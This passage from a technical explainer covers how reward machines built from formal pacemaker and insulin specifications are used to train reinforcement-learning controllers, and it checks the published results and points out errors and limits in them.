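The automaton accepts the trace if the next pace comes at 500 ms, but not if it comes at 400 ms, because the clock test then fails. The automaton still has a clock, much like the timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues, so the same few states would work for a limit of 500 ms or 600 ms.

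### From formula to machine with existing software

For the pacemakers, Komp and his co-authors relied on an existing tool, DCVALID, which handles time as a sequence of ticks. It translates each formula into *monadic second-order logic*, which can make statements about individual ticks and about sets of ticks. The set $VP$, for example, contains every tick at which the device paces the ventricle. For an interval from tick $b$ to tick $e$, the translation works like this:

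| Duration Calculus | Monadic second-order logic |
|---|---|
| $\lceil VP\rceil^{\bullet}$ | $b=e$, and $b$ belongs to the set $VP$ |
| $\ell=3$ | $e=b+3$ |
| $D_1\frown D_2$ | There is a tick $z$ between $b$ and $e$ such that $D_1$ holds from $b$ to $z$ and $D_2$ from $z$ to $e$ |
| $\Box D$ | $D$ holds from $b'$ to $e'$ for all ticks $b'\le e'$ between $b$ and $e$ |

A second program, MONA, turns these statements into an automaton. This is always possible because a finite-state machine can recognise any property of a finite sequence that this logic can express. MONA builds small automata for the simplest parts and combines them. For "and", it runs two automata side by side. For "not", it swaps the accepting and rejecting states. For "there is a tick $z$", it has to track every possible position of $z$ at once, which can turn an automaton with 10 states into one with as many as 1,024. MONA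 then merges states whose differences don't affect the result.

An automaton without a clock can check $e=b+3$ only by stepping through one state per tick. Komp calls this *unrolling* time. In his example, a rule with a lower rate interval of 10 ticks becomes an automaton with 15 states. This is why Komp's finished machines had a fixed pacing rate, and changing the rate also requires retraining the agent.

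Coarse ticks also limit the available settings. At 167 ms a tick, the nearest alternatives to 60 beats a minute are 72 (5 ticks) and 51 (7 ticks). The 462 ms upper rate limit falls between 2 and 3 ticks. Rounding down would allow paces that are too close together, so the designer has to round up to 500 ms, which lowers the maximum rate from 130 to 120 beats a minute. Finer ticks would solve this but add states to every timer.

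The theory of event-triggered formulas avoids the problem because its automata keep their clocks. The software chain did not preserve that advantage.

Keeping the counting separate from the rule might help. In *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi describe one finite-state machine that acts as a clock and another that gives the reward. The reward machine moves only when the clock ticks. A program can then combine the two into a single machine with at most as many states as the product of their sizes. A pacemaker designer could write a rule for 6 clock ticks, then raise the rate from 60 to 70 beats per minute without changing the rule, by shortening each tick from 167 to 143 ms.

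But the method discards everything that happens between ticks, including heartbeats, so the designer would need to store each beat until the next tick. A shorter tick would also shorten the refractory period, even if the patient's heart recovers no faster. The combined machine still contains the unrolled time, so the designer would still have to rebuild it for a new rate.

### Adding the reward

An automaton only accepts or rejects a trace. To turn it into a reward machine, Dole and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to each step that takes it to an accepting state and 0 to every other step. They prove that an agent which maximises this reward in the long run also maximises the probability of meeting the specification, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

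The proof applies only to the best policy and doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking of the others. Suppose the 6-tick machine gives a reward of 1 for every tick until the first violation. On a silent heart, never pacing gets a total of 5, while pacing every 3 ticks gets only 2. Like the earlier penalty of −1, this reward doesn't treat a missing heartbeat as worse than a fast one. So if training stops before the agent has learned to follow every rule, a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean safer treatment.

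### Two meanings of "correct"

To be correct, a reward machine must accept exactly the traces that satisfy its formula. A proof can show that a translation method always produces such a machine, and software can apply the method without the mistakes people make when they draw automata by hand. The formula must also match what the patient needs, which no translation tool can establish because the formula is its input.

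Komp's illustration of unrolling happens to show the difference. The rule is supposed to describe a heartbeat or pace, then a wait of one lower rate interval, then a pace:

$$(\lceil VS\rceil^{\bullet}\vee\lceil VP\rceil^{\bullet})\frown\lceil\neg VS\vee\neg VP\rceil^{lrl}\frown\lceil VP\rceil^{\bullet}$$

$VS$ is a sensed ventricular signal, and $lrl$ is the length of the wait. The middle part should state that the device neither senses nor paces during the wait. As printed, it has "or" where it needs "and", so it excludes only ticks at which both happen together. On a silent heart, a device that paced at all 10 ticks would satisfy it, which means 600 pulses a minute when the lower rate is set to 60 beats a minute. A reward machine translated perfectly from the formula would accept this pacing. One wrong symbol is easy to miss, though this formula is only an illustration and not part of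 the specification Komp used for training.

Researchers therefore also run their models to see what happens. Méry and Singh wrote the pacemaker requirements in a language called Event-B and proved properties of them, but according to Komp, they also had to simulate the model to find deadlocks and faulty logic. Dole and colleagues likewise warn that their method doesn't guarantee a correct controller and that developers must rigorously test whatever the agent learns.

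### Two difficult tests for the dual-chamber pacemaker

For the DDD pacemaker, Komp and his co-authors condensed 33 English requirements into 20 rules. Combining these into one automaton, as for VVI, would have produced far too many states, so they compiled each rule separately and ran the automata side by side, ordered so that each had its inputs before it took a step. They later used the same formulas to build a shield that blocked unsafe actions during training.

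They tested the collection on two scenarios. In *ventricular safety pacing*, the device senses a signal in the ventricle very soon after pacing the atrium. The signal could be an early heartbeat, or the ventricular wire may have picked up the atrial pulse. If the device treated the pulse as a heartbeat, the patient could miss a beat, so it paces the ventricle anyway when a short safety window ends. In the simulation, the atrial pace opened the window, a ventricular signal arrived inside it, and the device paced the ventricle exactly as the window closed.

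The other scenario combined several rules. The device paced both chambers, then sensed a ventricular signal during the ventricular refractory period and correctly did not count it as a beat. An early atrial beat followed. The ventricular pace due after it would have exceeded the upper rate limit, so the device delayed the pace until the limit allowed it, as required.

Dole and colleagues reported in 2023 that both scenarios worked. In his 2024 thesis, Komp noted an error in the second scenario. The ventricular signal should have restarted the refractory period, but the timer ran for its usual length and stopped. The output looked right because no further ventricular signal arrived during the time the restart would have added.

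Komp doesn't give a cause of the fault. The printed formula starts the refractory timer after a ventricular pace or any ventricular signal outside the blanking period, and its definition requires a restart if another such event occurs before the timer ends. The formula therefore seems to match the English requirement, and the fault probably arose later. The software may have translated the formula wrongly, the separate automata may have passed on a signal incorrectly, or somebody may have entered a formula slightly different from the printed one. Or the test signal may have fallen in the blanking period, in which case the formula would not have required a restart.

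Komp points out that the error didn't affect his next experiment, but it could matter to a patient. Without the restart, the device has the same weakness as the 6-tick table. It can register regular interference as heartbeats and withhold its pulses, even if the heart has stopped.

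## Training the agent against the machine

Once the requirements exist as a reward machine, an ordinary learning algorithm can train on it. Dole and colleagues used Q-learning, the update rule from the insulin example. Its table of estimated returns now needs an entry for every action in every product state:

$$Q(s,u,a)\leftarrow Q(s,u,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',u',a')-Q(s,u,a)\,\big]$$

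As before, $s$ is the environment's state and $u$ is the machine's. The reward $r$ now comes from the machine.

Take the original 6-tick machine, which gives +1 for a pulse on time and −1 for a violation. The heart is silent, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. The first time the agent paces in state 6, it earns +1 and the machine returns to state 1, where the best estimate is still 0. The estimate for pacing in state 6 becomes

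$$0+0.5\,(1+0.9\times 0-0)=0.5$$

On a later run, the agent waits in state 5. It earns no reward and moves to state 6, where the best estimate is now 0.5, so the estimate for waiting in state 5 rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over further runs, the credit for the pulse spreads back to states 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The agent first has to pace in state 6, after five waits in a row. An untrained agent that paces or waits with equal probability does this on a silent heart in 1 run out of 64. With an interval of 16 ticks, the chance falls to 1 in 65,536. Penalties for early pulses improve those odds by teaching the agent to wait, but a machine that gives rewards of only 0 or 1 has no penalties.

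### Updating every machine state at once

Toro Icarte and colleagues get more out of each step by using the machine's table. The machine was in one state when the agent acted, but a program can look up what the same event would have earned in any other. After each step, the program updates the estimate for every machine state $\bar u$, moving $Q(s,\bar u,a)$ towards

$$\delta_r(\bar u,\sigma)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q\big(s',\delta_u(\bar u,\sigma),a'\big)$$

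where σ is the set of labels that were true at that step. They call the extra data *counterfactual experiences*.

Suppose the agent sends its first pulse in state 3. With ordinary updates, it learns only that pacing in state 3 is bad. With counterfactual updates, the same pulse lowers the estimate for pacing to −0.5 in states 1 to 5 and raises it to 0.5 in state 6. The estimates for waiting are still 0, so the correct action has the higher estimate in all six states, even though the agent has never reached state 6.

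The method works because the machine's state does not affect how the environment (here, the patient) changes, so an observed transition is a valid sample for every machine state (*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, 2026). Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these updates still converges to the best policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

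Counterfactual updates help less with a more realistic heart model than with the silent heart, because the realistic model tracks the number of ticks since the last beat. If that count is part of $s$, it largely determines the machine's state. A pulse three ticks after a beat would then update the entry for "the heart beat three ticks ago and the machine is in state 6", which should never come up. Counterfactual updates are more useful when the same situation can arise in several machine states. For example, an insulin controller might follow stricter rules for some hours after low blood glucose. The same glucose reading and dose can occur under either set of rules, so one hour of experience improves the estimates for both.

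Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simulated running robot. In one task, the robot earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. With counterfactual updates, it learned to run about nine laps in 1,000 steps, while the same algorithm without them was still no better than random after 30 million steps. In another task, the robot earned 1,000 points only on reaching a distant point, so near the start it earned nothing, whatever state the machine was in. The updates helped unreliably in this task.

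Each step also takes more computation, since the program makes one update per machine state. *Do It for HER* (2026) generates still more data by combining counterfactual updates with hindsight replay, which treats a point that a failed run reached as if it were the goal. With a six-state machine, each real run produces 12 artificial ones.

Planning can reduce the experience an agent needs much further. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that is given the reward machine and learns a model of the environment. On the four largest benchmarks, the agent needed 3,800 to 5,800 interactions, while Q-learning with an update for every machine state needed half a million to ten million.

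### What a maximal reward guarantees

In the scheme that Dole and colleagues analyse, the agent earns 0 at each step until the machine accepts and 1 at every step from then on. Over a very long run, the average reward per step is 1 if the run meets the specification and 0 if it never does. Averaging over all possible runs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{average reward per step}]=\Pr(\text{the run meets the specification})$$

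A policy that maximises one side therefore maximises the other. The same reasoning works for a rule that the agent must never break, if the machine gives a reward of 1 per tick until the first violation and 0 from then on.

However, Q-learning maximises the discounted return, and heavy discounting can favour a quick success over a likely one. Suppose one policy meets the specification after 2 steps with probability 0.5, and another after 20 steps with probability 0.9. At γ = 0.9, their expected returns are 4.05 and 1.09, so Q-learning favours the less reliable policy. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 49.0 and 73.6. Some γ below 1 is always high enough to make the more reliable policy optimal, but it depends on transition probabilities that are unavailable to the agent.

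The full guarantee is that Q-learning converges to a policy with the highest possible probability of meeting the specification, under these conditions:

- The product has finitely many states, and the formula belongs to one of the restricted logics without $\int P$.
- The agent acts only at whole ticks.
- The learning rate α shrinks, but not too fast. Its values must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.
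- The agent tries every action in every product state again and again, without end.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

Real training is finite, so no trained agent fully meets these conditions. Toro Icarte and colleagues, for instance, kept α at 0.5 throughout their grid-world tests. Dole and colleagues acknowledge that when the transition probabilities are unknown, nobody can say in advance how many runs will be enough.

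The highest possible probability may also be low. If no policy can meet the specification more than 23% of the time, a policy that fails in 77% of runs satisfies the theorem. The theorem also does not cover the agent's behaviour while it learns. One of its conditions requires the agent to keep trying forbidden actions, such as pacing straight after a beat, so training has to take place on a simulated heart. The probability then applies to the simulated heart, and a patient's heart may behave differently.

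### The frozen lake

Dole and colleagues measured how close training comes to the best possible result on the "frozen lake", a standard grid puzzle. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one without entering a trap. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

A second set of rules adds a "wait" action and forbids taking the same action twice in a row. A third set also requires the agent to finish within 60 time units. The training software, Mungojerrie, can calculate the best possible probability from the full model, which the agent never receives.

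| Grid and rules | Product states | Training runs | Best possible | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, plain | 311 | 300,000 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 4×4, no repeats | 877 | 300,000 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| 4×4, no repeats, time limit | 138,286 | 75 million | 0.388 | 0.313 |
| 4×4, as above, less slippery | 138,286 | 75 million | 0.454 | 0.382 |
| 5×5, no repeats, time limit | 289,320 | 15 million | 0.996 | 0.788 |
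| 6×6, no repeats, time limit | 431,655 | 15 million | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| 8×8, plain | 1,424 | 600,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8×8, no repeats | 2,984 | 75 million | 0.230 | 0.000 |

On the plain 4×4 grid, the agent matched the best possible policy, partly by using the edge of the board to avoid traps. In a square with a trap to the east, it tried to move west, off the board. It could then only stay where it was or slip north or south, and both of those squares were safe.

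The time limit made the task harder and the table much larger. Komp explains that the product needs 60 copies of each state, one for each value of the clock. But the table grew 158-fold, so the copies can't explain all of the increase.

The agent did fairly well on the 6×6 grid with 431,655 states but failed completely on the 8×8 grid with 2,984, so size doesn't explain the worst result either. Some policy succeeds on that 8×8 grid 23% of the time, but Dole and colleagues report that the agent found no valid route in 15 million tries (their results list 75 million) because each run soon broke a rule. An agent that picks at random from five actions repeats its last one a fifth of the time. It would get through 50 more steps without a repeat in only about one of every 70,000 runs, and it would also have to avoid the traps. Until the first success, the reward is 0 whether or not the agent breaks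 the rule against repeating an action, so training doesn't teach it to avoid repeats.

Dole and colleagues write that wherever the agent fell short of the best value, it was still learning and should reach that value with more time. That is plausible where the agent reached 0.313 against a best value of 0.388, but where it never succeeded, it showed no sign of learning.

### An agent that waited for ever

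An early form of the no-repeats rules let the agent wait any number of times. Komp found that when the agent slipped into a square between two traps, it waited forever, because every move from that square carried at least a one-in-three risk of a trap, while waiting carried no risk.

Whether waiting forever is a mistake depends on the reward. If only reaching the goal counts, waiting forever earns 0, so any chance of reaching the goal is better. If a trap also carries a penalty equal to the goal's reward and there is no discounting, waiting is better whenever the agent is more likely to end in a trap than at the goal.

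The agent had followed one kind of rule and neglected another. A *safety* rule requires that something never happens, such as entering a trap, while a *liveness* rule requires that something eventually happens, such as reaching the goal. If an agent breaks a safety rule, the trace shows the exact step, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. But no finite trace can prove that an agent has broken a liveness rule, because it might still reach the goal later.

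An agent can satisfy many safety rules by doing nothing. An insulin pump can avoid giving too much insulin by giving none, and a pacemaker can avoid pacing too early by never pacing. Komp solved this problem on the lake by adding another safety rule, which forbids two waits in a row. The agent then had to take a risk at every other step if it stayed between the traps, so it left. In a less dangerous square, an agent could still stall indefinitely by alternating waits with harmless moves.

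A deadline rules that out as well. "Reach the goal within 60 time units" is a safety rule, because if the agent hasn't reached the goal when the time is up, the trace already shows a violation. Treatment rules should nearly always have deadlines, even though a deadline can make success less likely. On the 4×4 lake, the time limit halved the best possible probability of success.

### The single-chamber pacemaker

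For the VVI pacemaker, Dole and colleagues used a simple heart model. After every beat or pace, the model picks a random time for the next natural beat. At each tick the agent could pace or wait. They didn't give the agent the pacing interval or the refractory period, so it had to infer both from its rewards. The best possible probability of meeting the specification was 1.00 in all five tests.

| Interval, ticks | Refractory period, ticks | Product states | Training runs | Training time, seconds | Learned probability |
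|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 120 | 100,000 | 3.78 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 3 | 270 | 100,000 | 3.14 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 884 | 250,000 | 6.65 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 5 | 2,882 | 5 million | 171.3 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 6 | 4,360 | 10 million | 8.85 | 0.00 |

A learned probability of 1.00 is better evidence than a perfect score on test runs, because Mungojerrie calculates it from the model and so covers every rhythm the simulated heart can produce. The task was easy in one respect, since the product state includes the machine's state and the agent didn't have to count ticks. It only had to learn which states require a pulse, which a programmer can read directly from the simplified 6-tick table. The experiment therefore tests whether training can recover a known controller. Learning would be more useful where the rules leave the controller a choice.

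The number of states grew 36-fold while the interval grew less than threefold. Each state combines the machine's two counts with the heart model's own count of ticks and its scheduled time for the next beat. A longer interval allows more values for several of these at once, and the numbers of possible values multiply. At 60 beats a minute, the 14-tick agent worked in steps of 71 ms. If the number of states kept growing at the same rate, steps of 10 ms would need roughly 3.6 million states and steps of 1 ms about 16 billion.

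Komp attributes the failure at 16 ticks to the growing number of states, but 4,360 states with two actions make fewer than 9,000 table entries, far fewer than the lake agent handled. A correct first interval is rare at this length, although random choices on a silent heart should still produce about 150 in 10 million runs. The exploration or learning-rate settings may have been wrong for the longer interval.

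The training time of 8.85 seconds is also strange, since half as many runs at 14 ticks took 171.3 seconds. Neither Dole and colleagues nor Komp explains it. Nearly every run may have ended early at a violation, which is the reason Dole and colleagues give for the short training time on the 8×8 lake. If each step took as long to compute as in the 14-tick test, the failed runs lasted at most 26 ticks on average, out of a possible 1,000.

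The result of 0.00 doesn't show how bad the learned treatment was. Over an endless run, a policy that makes one random error in every thousand beats will eventually break a rule, so it would also score 0.00.

Replacing the table with a neural network can help when there are many states, because the network also estimates returns for states the agent has never visited. However, the proof that Q-learning converges then no longer applies. Yan and colleagues use neural networks with their reward machine for highway driving.

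### Paying for partial progress

Roy and colleagues argue that rewards of only 0 and 1 work poorly for teaching long tasks, and mention the Duration Calculus work as an example of this approach. In their test, a simulated taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. An agent that received 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise did not reliably learn the task. When the machine also gave a reward for each stage completed on time, the agent learned the stages one after another and eventually completed the task.

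The two cases had the same specification but different rewards, and rewarding progress can change which policy has the highest return. An agent might collect the early rewards and neglect the last stage. Potential-based shaping avoids this, and Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials directly from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any label true, find the best return from each state, and use the negative of that return as the potential.

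In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. The shaped reward is 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it, which encourages the agent to fetch it. But every state that ends the run must have a potential of zero, including the one for a broken decoration. Stepping on a decoration therefore gives the agent a bonus of 0.9 without coffee or 1 with it.

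Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but early in training it gives the agent a bonus for doing what it must not do. In a pacemaker, the agent would get a similar bonus for entering the violation state, which would offset part of the penalty. Shaping sped up Q-learning in the grid worlds but didn't help in the tasks with continuous measurements.

### Refining a requirement the agent cannot learn

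*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that changes the specification when an agent fails to learn it. AutoSpec works with tasks made up of stages. In each stage, the agent must reach one region while staying inside another. If the agent succeeds too rarely at a stage, AutoSpec examines a sample of its runs and tries several changes, starting with the smallest. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each type of change on a navigation task designed to require it.

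| Change to the specification | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target to the part that runs have reached | 15% | 85% |
| Forbid areas where runs have failed | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| Keep only the starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |

If none of these is enough, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another stage.

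In insulin dosing, the task might be to lower glucose from 300 mg/dL to below 180 without any reading under 70. AutoSpec could add a waypoint near 240, or forbid readings close to 70 if runs that reached them usually went on to fall below 70.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that meets the refined specification also meets the original. A refinement therefore can't permit anything the original forbade, but it may forbid more, including good treatment. The proof doesn't protect against mistakes in the original, such as the "or" in Komp's printed pacing formula.

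Dropping difficult starting points would be hard to justify in medicine. If the agent succeeds from 250 mg/dL but not from 350, the refined requirement may exclude patients at 350, who still need treatment. Excluding such cases may account for some of the rise from 40% to 80%.

AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. In a maze of 100 rooms, it raised the success rate from near zero to about 60% with a learning algorithm that explored one stage thoroughly before moving to the next. With an algorithm that spread its effort over all the stages, some stages had no successes, and AutoSpec could not refine them. It would have had the same problem on the 8×8 lake, where the agent never found a valid route. AutoSpec also cannot be used for the pacemaker, because its specification language covers only tasks that finish.

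## Reward machines learned from examples and plain language

Every reward machine described so far began with someone writing rules in logic or filling in a table of states. Komp cites a study by Greenman and colleagues in which even experienced practitioners made mistakes translating between English and linear temporal logic, most often from English to logic. An electrophysiologist, a doctor who specialises in heart rhythm, may not be able to write such a formula but can see from a recording that the pacemaker missed a beat. Komp and colleagues therefore tried to learn the reward from recordings marked right or wrong. They assumed that marking recordings is easier than writing logic, but did not test this on clinicians.

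The approach can also help engineers replace an old device whose documents are lost or out of date. The device may then be the only reliable record of how it should behave, so they can run it and collect traces.

### 11,000 marked traces

Komp and colleagues simulated a dual-chamber pacemaker connected to a heart that was either healthy or had one of five rhythm problems: complete block between the atria and ventricles, pauses in the natural rhythm, early ventricular beats, a block that drops every third ventricular beat, or a random rhythm. They made 6,000 bad traces, 1,000 for each of these six cases, in which the device missed a pace or added one at a random point. They also made 5,000 good traces, 1,000 for each case except complete block, where every good trace would have been the same. Each trace was 1,000 steps long.

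They then trained a neural network to classify the last action in a window of 20, 30, 50 or 100 steps as correct or incorrect, given that all the earlier actions were correct. They compared a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, with a transformer, which compares all the steps in the window with one another. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of positive cases that were found. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

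| Window, steps | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The missing good traces may have made the task slightly easier. A network could learn to label every window from a heart with complete block as wrong, and that label would always be correct in these data.

### Training a pacemaker on the classifier's verdicts

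The trained classifier replaced the reward machine. The agent acted for one window, and the classifier graded only the last action. A low grade reset the simulation. After each episode of 200 windows, the agent adjusted its policy to make well-graded actions more likely. Training ran for 50,000 episodes, or 10 million grades. The simulated heart beat at random times throughout, to expose the agent to as many different timings as possible.

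The researchers trained eight agents, one for each combination of network and window length. All eight learned the same controller, although the weakest classifier scored only 0.78. This is possible if the classifier's errors are scattered. Suppose a correct action should receive a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but the classifier gets 20% of cases wrong at random. Correct actions then receive 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2, so the agent still learns to prefer the correct ones. Concentrated errors are more dangerous. A classifier that is right 96% of the time could still be wrong about every signal in the refractory period, and the agent would then learn the wrong response to those signals.

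The classifier also had to grade windows unlike those it was trained on. Its training windows contained no errors before the last action, but an untrained agent makes errors constantly. The F1 scores don't measure the classifier's accuracy on windows with earlier errors.

### Sixteen hours, not 56 days

Komp and colleagues tested the trained agent on each of the six rhythms for 50,000 steps. The agent sent 6,045 atrial and 4,690 ventricular pulses, with none wrong and none missing. They report a total of 350,000 steps, or about 2.75 hours of real time, although six runs of 50,000 steps make 300,000.

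Komp's thesis reports 2 million steps, again without an error, and equates them with 56 days. The 56 days cannot be right, because each step would then last 2.4 seconds and the device has to be able to pace every second. The earlier figures imply about 28 ms a step, and the results for the heart with complete block confirm this. The agent paced that heart's atrium 1,429 times in 50,000 steps, or once every 35 steps, which is almost exactly one second at 28 ms a step. Two million steps therefore take about 16 hours. If the agent made a random error every five hours on average, a test of that length would still have about a 4% chance of finding none.

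The shortest window, 20 steps, may have been too short to judge the timing of atrial pulses. If the researchers divided the one-second interval as in Komp's worked example, about 26 steps separate a ventricular beat from the next atrial pace. A 20-step window would then contain only silence at both step 21 and step 26, so the classifier could not have distinguished an early atrial pulse from one delivered on time. Yet the agents trained with this window learned the same controller as the others.

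### What was left for the agent to learn

The extracted controller suggests an explanation. The researchers recorded every state and action that occurred in use and drew them as a 20-state machine, which a pacemaker designer inspected and found correct. Each state is named with eight bits that record which chamber the device is waiting for, whether that wait is still running, whether either chamber has just beaten, and which blanking and refractory periods are running.

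The agent does nothing in the 14 states where the wait is still running, and paces the chamber that is due in the other six, where the wait is over. So the first two facts determine every action.

The agent apparently received the timers as part of its state, since Komp describes reducing them to single bits to name the states. If so, the simulated device was already counting the ticks, determining which signals to treat as beats and restarting the right timers, which is much of what the 33 written requirements cover. The agent would only have had to learn to pace when a timer ran out, which would explain why a mediocre classifier and a short window were good enough.

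The diagram also leaves out durations. A bit shows that a refractory period is running, but not whether it lasts 200 ms or 350 ms, so two devices with different settings would produce the same diagram. The diagram includes only situations that occurred while the researchers were recording.

A person could check the 6-tick reward machine's 28 cases one by one. A neural classifier has no such table, so if it misjudges a rare rhythm, there is no faulty entry to find and correct. With this method, people can still inspect the controller's finished treatment rule, which partly makes up for being unable to check the reward that produced it.

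### The clinician who was not there

The researchers used a pacemaker automaton instead of a clinician to mark the traces. They had generated the automaton from the Duration Calculus specification of Dole and colleagues, so the experiment began with the formal specification that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. It shows that a network can learn to reproduce a formal pacemaker's classifications. If the automaton had the refractory fault that Komp found when he tested that specification, it would have marked the affected traces as good, and the classifier would have learned the fault as correct behaviour.

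Real clinicians would have to review about 86 hours of recordings (11,000 traces of 1,000 steps, at 28 ms a step). They would also have to say which action was wrong, since the classifier judges single actions. A missing beat is easy to see, but a pulse one step early is hard to spot because a step is only 0.7 mm wide on standard electrocardiogram paper, which moves at 25 mm a second. Two clinicians might also disagree about whether a borderline pulse was a mistake, whereas an automaton always applies the same rule.

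### Inferring a machine that people can read

Other papers infer an explicit state machine from examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) learns one from rewards that vary at random. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers one from an expert's behaviour, without any rewards. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains a neural network that has the structure of a reward machine.

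| Method | Needs | Guarantees | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corazza and colleagues | Labels, observed rewards and a known limit on their noise | An optimal policy after unlimited training, if noise does not hide the differences between rewards | Simulated mining and farming |
| Shehab and colleagues | A model of the environment, the expert's action probabilities after each history, and a limit on the machine's size | A machine that fits all histories up to a calculable length also fits longer ones | Two tasks on 4×4 grids |
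| Dewidar and Umili | Observed rewards, and a chosen number of labels and machine states | Nothing formal | Navigation from coordinates or images |

Noisy rewards are a problem for inference because an ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same sequence of labels. If two identical sequences receive rewards of 0.95 and 1.03, no ordinary machine fits both. Corazza and colleagues give each transition an average reward and accept any observed reward within a set distance of it. When a reward falls outside that distance, their program first tries to adjust the averages. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the conflicting runs found so far. In the farming task, an older method that requires exact rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. A method that repeats each run and averages the results got stuck because the same run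 rarely recurred.

This kind of noise is a poor match for a clinician's occasional mistakes. If correct actions earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, a wrong mark is off by 1. Accepting both marks for the same action would require a permitted distance of at least 0.5, but then a one-state machine that always outputs 0.5 would fit every possible mark. Parac and colleagues address the separate problem of inferring a machine when the labels themselves are unreliable.

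Shehab and colleagues start from the observation that if an expert acts differently in the same situation after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. For example, if an expert waits when a heart has been silent for three ticks but paces it after six, the expert must be tracking something that the present silence does not show. Their program collects such pairs of histories and searches for labels and transitions that lead the two histories in each pair to different states. An existing method then supplies the reward values.

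The history length that guarantees success is the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed machine size. For a 4×4 grid and a machine of up to four states, that is 256 steps. In the tests, 9 steps were enough to recover the right machine, apart from the names of its states and labels. But in a four-room patrol task, even 9 steps produced about 414 million pairs. The researchers therefore wrote a second version that queries only pairs on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly split, so that each answer can rule out about half of them. This version needed 292,000 pairs and half the computing time, and in its better setting it found the right machine in 97% of trials.

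The harder condition to meet in medicine is that the expert's behaviour must be optimal for some reward machine. The program searches for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, so if clinicians habitually respond too late to low glucose, the inferred reward will favour a late response. The method also needs the probability of each action after each history, but hospital records contain only samples of what clinicians did. Shehab and colleagues say that these probabilities could be estimated, and describe their work as a foundation and not yet a practical tool.

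One part of Dewidar and Umili's network turns each raw observation into probabilities for a set of labels, and another stores the probability of moving from each machine state to every other. Training adjusts both parts until the network predicts the rewards the agent has observed, while a temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 so that the result resembles an ordinary state machine. Agents that used the network generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially in tasks with items they had to avoid. The researchers gave the network the true number of labels, five, which a designer would not usually know. The learned labels also have no names, so in a pacemaker someone would still have to work out whether "label 3" meant a sensed beat, a refractory signal or some mixture of the two.

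### A surgeon's description as a formula

Clinicians can also explain a procedure in words. Komp tried this with cataract surgery, in which a surgeon breaks up a clouded lens with ultrasound and replaces it. Two ophthalmologists wrote a paragraph about which tools they use and when. Komp gave it to ChatGPT 4.0 with short traces of tool use, taken from a database of surgical videos, and asked for a formula in linear temporal logic. The model returned

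$$G\big((BF\vee SIK)\rightarrow X(PIK\wedge X(VC\wedge X(PH\wedge X(IAH\wedge X(II\wedge X\,MM)))))\big)$$

$G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step", so the formula requires that whenever the surgeon uses the forceps ($BF$) or the small knife ($SIK$), the next six steps use, in order, the main knife ($PIK$), the cannula that injects a protective gel ($VC$), the ultrasound handpiece ($PH$), the irrigation handpiece that flushes out debris ($IAH$), the lens injector ($II$) and the manipulator ($MM$).

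The order is roughly right, but the formula is unusable. The forceps hold the eye steady throughout the operation. The "always" restarts the sequence at every step where they are in use, so the surgeon would have to use the main knife at every following step. The "or" permits an operation in which the surgeon never picks up the forceps. The formula also does not account for tools used together, although the ophthalmologists had explained that the manipulator may help the ultrasound handpiece break up a hard lens.

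### Repairing the formula against traces

Komp then submitted the formula to Janaka, a repair tool that Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) describe in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*. Janaka works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes several formulas from a description and some example traces.
2. The tool scores how well each formula fits the traces, with a preference for simple ones. If a condition holds for three steps in a row, "always" scores better than "now, next and the step after".
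3. If no formula scores well enough, the tool takes the best ones and blanks out randomly chosen parts.
4. A constraint solver fills the blanks with whatever gives the highest score.

For the cataract formula, the result was

$$X\big((BF\wedge SIK)\rightarrow X(PIK\wedge X(VC\wedge X(PH\wedge X(VC\wedge X(II\wedge X\,MM)))))\big)$$

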